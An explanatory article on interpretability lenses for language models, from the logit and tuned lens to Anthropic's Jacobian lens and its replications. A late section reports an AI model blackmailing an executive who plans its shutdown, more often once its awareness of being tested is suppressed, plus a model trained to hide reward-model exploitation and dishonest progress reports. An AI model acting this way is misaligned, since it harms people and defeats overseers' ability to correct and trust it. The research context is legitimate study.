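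### Why the lens can work, and why it need not

The transformer's design doesn't guarantee that applying the unembedding to a middle layer's hidden state gives a meaningful prediction. Each layer could rotate the hidden state arbitrarily, and the next layer's matrices could undo the rotation. Such a model could compute the same output as GPT-2, but the logit lens would show nonsense until the final layer.

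nostalgebraist gives two reasons why trained models mostly don't do this. The first is the residual stream, in which a layer that adds little leaves the vector in the same basis, whereas a rotation would have to be learned. The second is weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Changing something by 4 in one layer costs 16 under such a penalty, while changing it by 1 in each of four layers costs only 4. Training therefore favours many small steps in the same direction.

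Some models depart from these tendencies. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens worked poorly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. On one passage, it gave nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and the small OPT model, the lens's top token was often the *input* token in more than half of the layers, the opposite of what GPT-2 seemed to show.

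### Splitting the logits by layer

The last hidden state is the sum of the starting vector and the vectors that the layers add to it. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so a token's logit splits into one contribution from the starting vector and one from each layer. In the toy model with the tokens "cup", "glass", "bowl" and "the", the final vector was (2, 1, 0). Suppose the vector halfway through the network was (1, 0, 1), so the later layers added (1, 1, −1).

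| Token | Logit from the middle vector | Added by later layers | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| glass | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| bowl | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| the | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

If we ignore normalisation, the lens gives "bowl" a probability of 0.35 at the middle layer, "glass" 0.31 and "cup" 0.21. The later layers raise "cup" the most, making it the most likely token. Researchers call this way of measuring each layer's contribution direct logit attribution. It also works for single attention heads, because each head's output is also one of the terms added to the activation vector.

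*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook treatment, justifies the logit lens by calling the final logit a linear function of the summed layer outputs. This is true only once the divisor used in normalisation is fixed. Suppose that (2, 1, 0) is the hidden state before RMSNorm, and that all the learned weights equal 1. Its root mean square is about 1.29, so RMSNorm divides every number in the table by 1.29, and the columns still add up exactly. For "bowl", the middle vector contributes 1.16 and the later layers −0.39, for a total of 0.77. But the logit lens divides the middle vector by its own root mean square, about 0.82, so it gives "bowl" a logit of 1.84 rather than the 1.16 that the middle vector contributes to the final logit.

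The divisor also depends on all the contributions. Removing one layer's output would rescale all the others, so a contribution of 2 does not mean that the logit would fall by 2 without that layer. (LayerNorm's other step, subtracting the average entry, avoids this problem because it can be applied to each contribution separately.) Direct attribution also leaves out indirect effects. The later layers computed (1, 1, −1) from a stream that already contained (1, 0, 1), so the earlier layers are partly responsible for "cup".

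### The tuned lens

In terms of this split, the logit lens sets everything that the later layers would add to zero. Belrose and colleagues argue that zero is an arbitrary choice. Suppose that the later layers of the toy model add something close to (1, 1, −1) on every text. The logit lens would then overrate "bowl" on every text, even though the model regularly corrects for this. Adding a constant vector to the hidden state would fix the problem. If different layers also use different bases, a matrix could convert one to the other. The tuned lens learns both for each layer:

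$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts only the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution.

To measure bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many texts and compared the average at each layer with the average at the output. For the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, the difference was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had much less bias, and its perplexity was lower in every model family tested, with models of up to 20 billion parameters. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that after the seventh layer of a 12-layer model, the logit lens gave the correct next token 10.8% of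 the time and the tuned lens 19.0%. After the last layer, both reached 39.0%.

There is also direct evidence that the basis changes. A layer's covariance matrix describes how the entries of its hidden states vary together. In Pythia-12B, the further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices were, even with a couple of outlier dimensions removed. The matrices also often changed sharply at the last layer. A lens trained for one layer did worse on another layer the less similar the layers' matrices were.

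Belrose and colleagues then tested whether the lens relies on the same parts of the vector as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed each one from the hidden states while the model ran. They removed a direction by setting the vector's component along it to its average value. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model. In a second test, on Pythia-160M, they replaced the ten most influential directions with values from another text and checked whether the lens's and the model's outputs shifted towards the same tokens. The shifts agreed more at later layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

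The main objection to the tuned lens is that it can produce a prediction the model has not yet formed. It is trained to match the final output, so it can use anything in the middle vector that helps forecast that output. For example, a model might encode at layer 10 that the text asks for a capital and that the country is France, but look up the answer only at layer 25. A linear map fitted at layer 10 can raise the logits of all capitals in response to the first fact and of all French things in response to the second. "Paris" gets both increases, so it ranks first fifteen layers before the model retrieves it.

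Belrose and colleagues point out that matching the model's output, and not the true next token, gives the lens no incentive to learn more than the model has learned. But that only limits the lens to what the model knows by its last layer. The causal tests don't settle the matter either. Removing the direction for "France" would change both the lens's output and the model's, even if the model uses that direction only at layer 25. What a tuned lens measures is how well a linear map can already forecast the final output. (The Jacobian lens, a newer method, instead gets its map from how later outputs respond to small changes in the vector.)

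### Do multilingual models pass through English?

The choice of lens greatly affects the answer to whether models trained mostly on English use English internally. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one translation task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word such as "fleur", and the model had to continue with 花, "flower". The researchers used only single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations, so they could follow the probabilities of both words from layer to layer.

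"Do Llamas Work in English?" uses the logit lens instead of a tuned lens because a tuned lens is trained to turn middle-layer vectors into the final Chinese output. If the model did pass through English, that training would "optimize away" the evidence.

In the 80-layer version of Llama-2, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability in the first 40 layers, where the lens gave an almost uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The English word dominated from about layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word took over in the last ten layers. The pattern was similar in the smaller versions, for other languages, and on a fill-in-the-blank task. It was weaker when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word. In that case, the probability of the Chinese token rose alongside that of the English one, or faster.

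Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers encode concepts. They prefer this explanation to the idea that the model translates into English, works out the answer and translates it back. They measured how much of the hidden state points in directions that token rows occupy. This share stayed low until about layer 70, when it suddenly rose, so most of the vector had little to do with any particular token during the "English" phase. In their account, the concept of a flower happens to lie closer to the row for "flower" than to the row for 花 because the model saw so much English. The lens must express every vector in tokens, so it shows the English word.

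Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) went further in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, arguing that models make key decisions in a space close to English. They applied the logit lens while four newer models wrote whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote about a boat on a lake in French, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English equivalent appeared before "du" or "le". For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages. Adding English topic vectors to the hidden states also steered the models better than adding vectors made from the output language. This result supports their argument without relying on the logit lens, though a concept space with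 an English bias could also explain it. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) still describes both interpretations as current.

Some of the English that the logit lens shows in middle layers comes from the lens itself. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same hidden states: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a regional method, which statistically models where each language's hidden states lie in activation space. The logit lens gave the most English, and its difference from the regional method was clearest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. The tuned lens tended to give the language of the task, as expected if it forecasts the output. In the two models with public training checkpoints, the regional method and the lens-based one rarely agreed on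 the dominant language at any stage of training. Bayazit and colleagues could not say which method is right, because nobody knows the true internal language, or whether there is one.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, avoid this problem with an experiment that doesn't use the unembedding. They looked for sentences that Gemma-3-4B translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the hidden state at the last position of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time, and let the model continue. Before layer 15 of 34, this had almost no effect. At layers 15 and 16, the output switched to English whether the copied vector came from the same sentence, another sentence or an average over all of them. A vector from the same sentence began to do better than the others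 only at layer 17.

Multiple-choice questions about a passage gave the same result. Copying the vector from the same question in a language the model answers correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying vectors from other questions left accuracy near chance. When the copied vector came from a translation into a language other than English, the output language switched only around layer 24. In two other models, the answer also changed at an earlier layer than the output language.

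This supports the idea of an English default in the middle layers, but it fits neither account perfectly, because the preference for English could be transferred one layer before any content. If English appeared only because concepts lie near English words, one would expect both to become transferable at the same layer. However, a one-layer gap is small, and the experiment covers only the last position of the prompt, so the model may well have computed the content earlier at other positions.

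### When predictions settle

Several recent studies use lenses to measure how early a model arrives at its final answer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four models and describes a pattern it calls "guess-then-refine". At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, such as "the", compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these early guesses. When the model's final prediction was a determiner, such as "the" or "a", that token first ranked top at around layer 5 on average, compared with closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. In three-token answers, such as "New York City", the first token appeared at around layer 27, the second at around 20 and the third at around 12.

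The lens, rather than the model, may be producing the "guess". When a vector contains almost no information about the next token, a lens trained to match the final output does best by predicting each token at its overall frequency. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with the influence of the most frequent token reduced by a factor of 1,000, and that token still dominated the predictions at early layers. This makes a simple frequency bias less likely, but it doesn't show that the model itself is predicting "the".

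The evidence on multiple-choice questions is stronger because part of it doesn't depend on the lens. In the tuned lens's readings, models seemed to rank the valid options (A, B, C and D) highest before choosing between them. To test this, the researchers copied hidden states from a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", into a run on a multiple-choice question. When they copied states at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. When they copied them after a certain layer, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. On average, this layer matched the one where the valid options first ranked highest in the lens's readings.

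Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, applied the logit lens to six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. A token counted as settled at the first layer where the lens's top token matched the model's final choice and stayed the same in all later layers. In five of the six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share was 85% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and 33% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The logit lens misses predictions that earlier layers hold in a different basis, so these figures probably overstate how late tokens settle. The Llama model also tended to fall into loops, with only 45 distinct tokens in one run of 2,048, so its early settling may not carry over to ordinary text.

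In models trained to reason step by step, late settling may be a sign of more demanding computation. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, counted the tokens whose lens distribution came close to the final one only in the last 15% of layers. Words such as "and" and "is" usually settled early, while the answer itself and tokens after an operator such as "+" or "=" settled late. They sorted a model's responses to mathematics and science questions into five groups by their share of late tokens, and correlated that share with accuracy. The average correlation over eight model settings and four benchmarks was 0.687. For response length it was −0.594, so longer responses tended to be less accurate.

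Correlating five group averages makes the relationship look stronger than correlating single answers would. There were also exceptions, such as a correlation of −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on one set of competition problems. Still, all the comparisons are between answers from the same model, so a general tendency of the lens to show predictions too late should affect them less than it would affect comparisons between models.

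The last layers can also determine whether a model follows an instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* used the logit lens to track the probability of a word that a 28-layer model had been told not to use. Up to layer 21, the probability was close to zero whether or not the model went on to obey. It then rose until about layer 25, after which it fell if the model obeyed and kept rising if it didn't. A small study by Kongmanee (2025), *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, found that when the relevant document was in the middle of a long prompt, the correct answer took more layers to become final after it first appeared.

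Later layers do not always improve the prediction. Halawi and colleagues gave models example questions with wrong answers before the real question. Using the logit lens, they found that these misleading examples often affected predictions from earlier layers less than the final output. Belrose and colleagues repeated this with the tuned lens on BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens doesn't work well. In three of these models, accuracy with the misleading examples peaked at an early layer and dropped to chance by the last layer.

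## Which words does a middle-layer vector dispose the model to say later?

The logit lens and the tuned lens both turn a middle-layer vector into a distribution over the next token. But much of what a model computes at one position becomes useful only at later positions. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model retrieves information about the player, including basketball and Chicago, before the text has mentioned a sport. "Basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Jordan", so a next-token lens can easily miss it.

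In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. This method estimates which words a vector makes the model more likely to say, either now or later. The researchers also claim that the directions the lens finds serve as a kind of working memory for reasoning that the model never writes down.

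### The average Jacobian

A derivative is the rate at which a function's output changes when its input changes slightly. If the input and the output are both lists of numbers, there is one rate for each pair of an input entry and an output entry. The Jacobian is the table of all these rates. For the function that turns (*a*, *b*) into (*a* × *b*, *a* + *b*), the Jacobian at (2, 3) is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

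The top row shows how the product changes. Raising *a* by 0.01 raises the product by 0.03, and raising *b* by 0.01 raises it by 0.02. At (2, 5) the 3 in that row would be a 5, because the effect of *a* depends on *b*. A Jacobian therefore describes a function only near the point where it is computed.

For the J-lens, the input is the hidden state $h_{l,t}$ after layer *l* at position *t*. The output is the final hidden state at position *t′*, which is either the same position or a later one that the change reaches through attention. Gurnee and colleagues computed these Jacobians on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to a model's training data, and averaged them over positions and prompts:

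$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

This gives one matrix per layer, with *d* rows and *d* columns. To read a hidden state, one multiplies it by the matrix and then applies the model's own normalisation, unembedding $W_U$ and softmax:

$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l))$$

The matrix measures the effect of tiny changes, but the lens applies it to the whole vector, so the result is only an approximation. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main test model, the researchers actually stopped at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.)

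If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. Because the later layers only add to $h_l$, the Jacobian at the same position is the identity plus the Jacobian of the additions. The logit lens omits the second term, which is small near the end of the network, so the two lenses agree closely there.

In the toy model with "cup", "glass", "bowl" and "the", the correction can move "cup" above "bowl". The middle vector was (1, 0, 1), for which the logit lens ranked "bowl" first. Suppose the later layers typically turn an increase in the third entry into an equal increase in the second entry of the final vector, and pass changes in the first two entries through unchanged. Then $J_l h_l$ is (1, 1, 0). If we ignore normalisation, the logits are 2 for "cup", 1.8 for "glass" and 0.5 for "bowl".

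Averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt also reflects how the model is using a concept in that prompt. If the task is to give the opposite of a word, a push towards "small" may make "big" more likely. Over many prompts, such special uses should mostly cancel out and leave the general tendency to say "small". With just ten prompts, the J-lens was already better than both older lenses at finding unspoken concepts, and more prompts helped only modestly.

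The basketball example suggests why including later positions matters. As the reviewer points out, a version of the lens that counts only effects on the same position does only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests, so most of the improvement comes from counting effects on later tokens.

### Derivatives and fitted maps

The tuned lens fits its matrices to the model's final output, so it can show an answer before the model has retrieved it. Gurnee and colleagues saw this on a prompt that requires the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, on their depth scale of 0 (the bottom of the network) to 100 (the top). The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah".

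They then tested the lenses on six sets of prompts, each requiring a known concept as an intermediate step that appears in neither the text nor the answer. The J-lens found the concept most reliably in all six sets. The tuned lens was the least reliable overall, but it was the best at predicting the model's next token. The J-lens was the worst at that through most of the network, behind even the logit lens.

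In theory, the difference between the two approaches is less clear-cut. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the average of the later final hidden states as a function *f* of the vector *h*. If *h* follows a Gaussian distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right side is the slope of the least-squares fit. So for Gaussian vectors, averaging derivatives and fitting a line would produce the same matrix, and the J-lens would be no more causal than a regression.

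This doesn't happen in a real model, because hidden states aren't Gaussian and the later states also depend on the vectors at other positions. If "France" at one position usually comes with "capital" at another, a regression attributes some of the second vector's effect to the first. A derivative doesn't, because it changes one vector and holds the others fixed. Yan and colleagues' derivation deals with non-Gaussian states but not with the influence of other positions. In Qwen3-8B, they found that the errors from non-Gaussian vectors and from the network's non-linearity both shrink towards the last layer, which may help explain why the J-lens works badly in early layers.

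Yan and colleagues also found that the average hides large differences between positions. A small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or its neighbours, and others involve a few positions that influence, or depend on, many others. When they rebuilt the lens from only the 20% of pairs with the largest Jacobians, the right unspoken concept appeared among the lens's top ten tokens at an average of 22.1 places in the grid of layers and positions, up from 18.7. The gain was uneven, with none on multi-step questions. Keeping only 1% of pairs made the lens worse than the original.

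### The J-space

At each layer $l$, a token's vector is its row of $W_U J_l$. Apart from normalisation, the token's score is the dot product of this vector with the hidden state. The vocabulary has more tokens than the hidden state has entries, so almost any hidden state can be written as a sum of token vectors in many different ways. We therefore learn nothing about a hidden state from the fact that it can be written as such a sum.

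It does say something if a few are enough. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all vectors of the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0$$

where the $v_i$ are token vectors and *k* is small, usually at most 25. With *k* = 1, the J-space would be a bundle of rays from the origin, one for each token. With *k* = 2, it would also include the flat wedge between each pair of rays. It is not a subspace, because the sum of two vectors in it may need more than *k* tokens.

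Any hidden state splits into a J-space part, which is the nearest such sum of token vectors, and a remainder. An algorithm searches for this sum by adding token vectors step by step. In the middle layers, about 25 token vectors typically improve the fit more than random directions do. Together they explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explain, so most of what a hidden state encodes lies outside the J-space.

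Looking at the top 25 tokens doesn't imply that the model can represent 25 separate things at once. When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read ranked in the top 25 in at least one middle layer, and only one or two did in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared once the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. These related token vectors may just be the lens's closest approximation to a single concept, "animal".

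### Naming a concept

The researchers mostly tested the J-space by swapping an activation's values along two token vectors, as described in the first section. In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, which the model then gave as "Soccer". When they swapped the values along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors, the model said "Rugby".

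This is not very surprising, since the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. A harder test is whether other directions that encode the same concept work equally well. For this test, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept without the lens. They recorded the hidden state just before the model's response to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a J-space part, made of 16 token vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance. They repeated the swap with each part, and used a similar split in the reasoning experiments below.

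| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: target among the top five outputs | Two-step question: target answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The researchers scaled all the changes in the naming experiment to the same size, so the 59% shows that the J-space part points in a very effective direction, but not how much it contributes at its natural length. The last row is more informative about that contribution. A change to the remainder can lead later layers to write the concept back into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this, changing the remainder had no effect.

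In a related experiment, researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model didn't say "lightning" until it reached the point in its answer where it had to name the thought. This shows that a token vector does not simply force the model to say a word.

### Thinking of one thing while writing another

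In another experiment, the model had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. The researchers applied the lens at "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first across a range of layers, "lemon" appeared at some of them, and words such as "imagine" and "thinking" also ranked high. In the last few layers, the lens switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven".

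Without an instruction, the target concept almost never appeared. When the model was told to ignore the concept, it still appeared, but much less often than when the model was told to concentrate on it. Part of the effect is priming, because mentioning a concept in the prompt brought it into the J-space almost as often as asking the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept hardly reduced how often it appeared.

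A second test separates the J-space from the model's encoding of the text itself. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. The word "python" rose in the lens, but the activations barely moved along a direction outside the J-space that distinguishes real Python from JavaScript. Real Python code moved them along it by several standard deviations.

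### Unspoken steps in reasoning

The evidence for a working memory comes mainly from questions with an intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider and that a spider has eight legs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

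A simpler explanation, which the reviewer takes seriously, is that the vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for capitals. Replacing "France" with "China" would then also replace part of "Paris" with part of "Beijing", and the answer would change even if the model never used France as an intermediate step. If this explanation were right, swapping the country and swapping the city should start to work at similar depths. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which the reviewer considers good evidence against the simpler explanation.

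Similarly, for "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens on Opus 4.5 ranked 21 highest at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers checked this order without the lens. They took the average hidden state over prompts in which the first sum equals some other number, subtracted the average over prompts in which it equals 21, and added the difference at one layer at a time. This changed the answer only around layer 71. The same procedure changed the answer around layer 79 for 42 and in the last few layers for 49.

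A word the model is disposed to write later also influences the words before it. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, which the model ended with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "the morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so "coming" must have depended on "fight".

If the J-space is a shared memory, different computations should be able to use the same vector. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping one word's vector for another's, such as "France" for "China", in questions about capitals, languages and continents. Over 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with number words.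 Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or the vectors for words like "three" don't match the directions it uses for them. The evidence for a shared format is strong for countries but patchy for the J-space as a whole.

### Where the lens works, and what the model can do without it

In roughly the first third of the network, the lens gives mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, it shows concepts that often stay at the top over several neighbouring positions. After that, it mostly shows the next token. The early noise could mean that the lens fails in those layers, and the researchers can't rule that out.

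One experiment that doesn't depend on the lens suggests that the hidden state starts to behave differently at about layer 38. The researchers replaced the input embedding of a country in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other as they changed the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one or the other and switched abruptly between them.

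Some of what the model does with a concept doesn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage followed by a question, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the question's tokens. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into it. The results were similar across eight passages.

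In another case, the information entered the J-space only when a question required it. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't affect where the model broke its lines.

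Another experiment suppressed the J-space as a whole. At every position and over a range of layers, it removed the hidden state's components along the ten most active token vectors, except those for tokens the model was about to output anyway. Even the strongest version hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar, or finding an answer in a passage. But accuracy on two-step questions dropped to almost zero, and performance on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

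Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model needs the J-space for flexible reasoning but not for routine processing. However, most of the tasks that survived its suppression have short answers from a limited set, while many that suffered require free writing, which may just be easier to disrupt. But on school mathematics problems, the model coped with the suppression much better when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, which is the opposite of what we would expect if that were the full explanation. Writing a result down may replace holding it in the J-space, which would explain the difference. The researchers have no rule for predicting which new tasks will need the J-space.

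### One token at a time

The lens can only show concepts that have a token of their own. For a model considering blackmail, it showed "black" and "ext", probably the start of "extortion". For "photosynthesis", it could show only "phot". The lens also doesn't show how the model connects concepts, though "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear in the list.

Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for longer words. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word, averaged the hidden states just before it would appear, and adjusted the result for how hidden states normally vary. On two-step questions, the template lens found intermediate concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, while the J-lens got much worse as the words got longer. Like the tuned lens, though, the template lens sometimes gives the final answer too early.

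### The review and the replications

The basketball example comes from a public review that Anthropic invited, posted on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer is convinced that models have some space for storing intermediate results, and that the J-lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. The reviewer found the rhyme and arithmetic experiments among the most persuasive, along with one in which the model stored "repeat" or "switch" at a full stop before choosing between A and B. The reviewer is less sure of the detailed claims about the structure of the J-space, which may not hold in other models.

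The reviewer, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, also tried to replicate the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a lens computed from 25 prompts. Swaps had a weak effect on which item the model named, and telling the model what to think about had a moderate effect. The layers formed bands as they had in Claude, but less clearly. The tests on multilingual prompts and misspelled words replicated, and the reviewer also counts the word-association test as a success despite its low scores. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.

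The review still describes the core claims as replicated. That seems fair for the lens as a way of reading vectors, but less fair for the claim about working memory, because most of the failures are in the experiments that best support it. The two-step result does not rule out the "France plus capital" explanation for Qwen. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and contained too many closely related pairs, and that experimental errors or the weaker model may explain the other failures.

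One new finding from the Qwen experiments involved Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases, such as 是什么意思 ("what does it mean"). These tokens appeared in the lens on ambiguous text, including puns, crossword clues and unexpected line breaks. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally recognised the pun. When the researchers subtracted the vectors for these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. This evidence is preliminary because the researchers chose the prompts by hand, and removing the vectors' components instead of subtracting the vectors had little effect.

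Other reactions have been more sceptical. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method failed on that model. GPT-2 is older and far smaller than the Claude models, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have a comparable J-space. The forum post *Trying to grok Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the method "a neat idea but not a big deal" and describes the questions behind it as more promising.

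Further tests should be fairly easy, because a lens takes little compute to produce and several are already public. *Jacobian Lens* provides lenses that anyone can explore online. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* covers eight models and adds a variant that changes how gradients pass back through the network.

### Finding hypotheses about a model's behaviour

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to look for motives that a model doesn't state. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. While the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 normal runs. The researchers then removed the components of its activations along the vectors for "fake", "scenario", "benchmark" and similar tokens. With these removed,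 the model wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

They conclude that awareness of the test had been holding back some bad behaviour. The reviewer thinks the effect is probably real, but removing the vector for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake". A model that hasn't written that a situation is fake may then reason differently, so part of the change in behaviour could come from the text rather than from an unstated belief.

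The lens also worked on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide this aim. On ordinary prompts, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 tokens at the start of the answer. The lens showed neither word in a comparison model, and the logit lens showed neither in the model trained to exploit biases. The reviewer was impressed but warned that such artificial training can make a narrow subject show up in a model's activations all the time, so real cases could be much harder to detect.

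In an automated test, an AI agent judged 18 claims about Claude Opus 4.6 from six transcripts. It did slightly better overall with the J-lens than with sparse autoencoders. With the J-lens, it also matched an agent that used natural language autoencoders, which describe a vector in sentences, on four of the six transcripts. On the other two it did clearly worse, scoring 6.0 against 9.9 and 4.5 against 10.0. The correct answers came from earlier work with natural language autoencoders, so the comparison favours that method.

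The reviewer would use the J-lens early in an investigation to suggest explanations that nobody had thought of, then use other methods to confirm them. The reviewer expects many false positives, from noise in the method and from people reading too much into lists of words, and would like data on how common they are. The lens might also miss a harmful behaviour that has become so routine that, like writing Spanish, it doesn't pass through the J-space. An unremarkable list of words therefore doesn't show that a model is safe.

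The link between the J-space and behaviour also suggested a training method. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks with questions about honesty and other principles, and trained it only on its answers. They then tested it without interruptions, on cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection brought the score back to 0.22, but had no effect on the model without this training. The reviewer liked the method but pointed out that several other theories could have inspired it, so its success is only weak evidence for this one.

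### What "workspace" means here

The name comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness from neuroscience. It holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. Philosophers use the term "access consciousness" for this availability for reasoning and speech, and distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience.

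Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space only with the first of these, and take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Their claim about function is that the model can report what is in the J-space, that several computations can use it, and that the J-space has limited capacity. The model's weights also fit this claim, since MLP blocks in the middle layers amplify token vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. But the brain's workspace relies on signals that loop back, and a transformer has no such loops while it computes a token. The researchers also haven't shown that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate specialised modules, as the theory would require.

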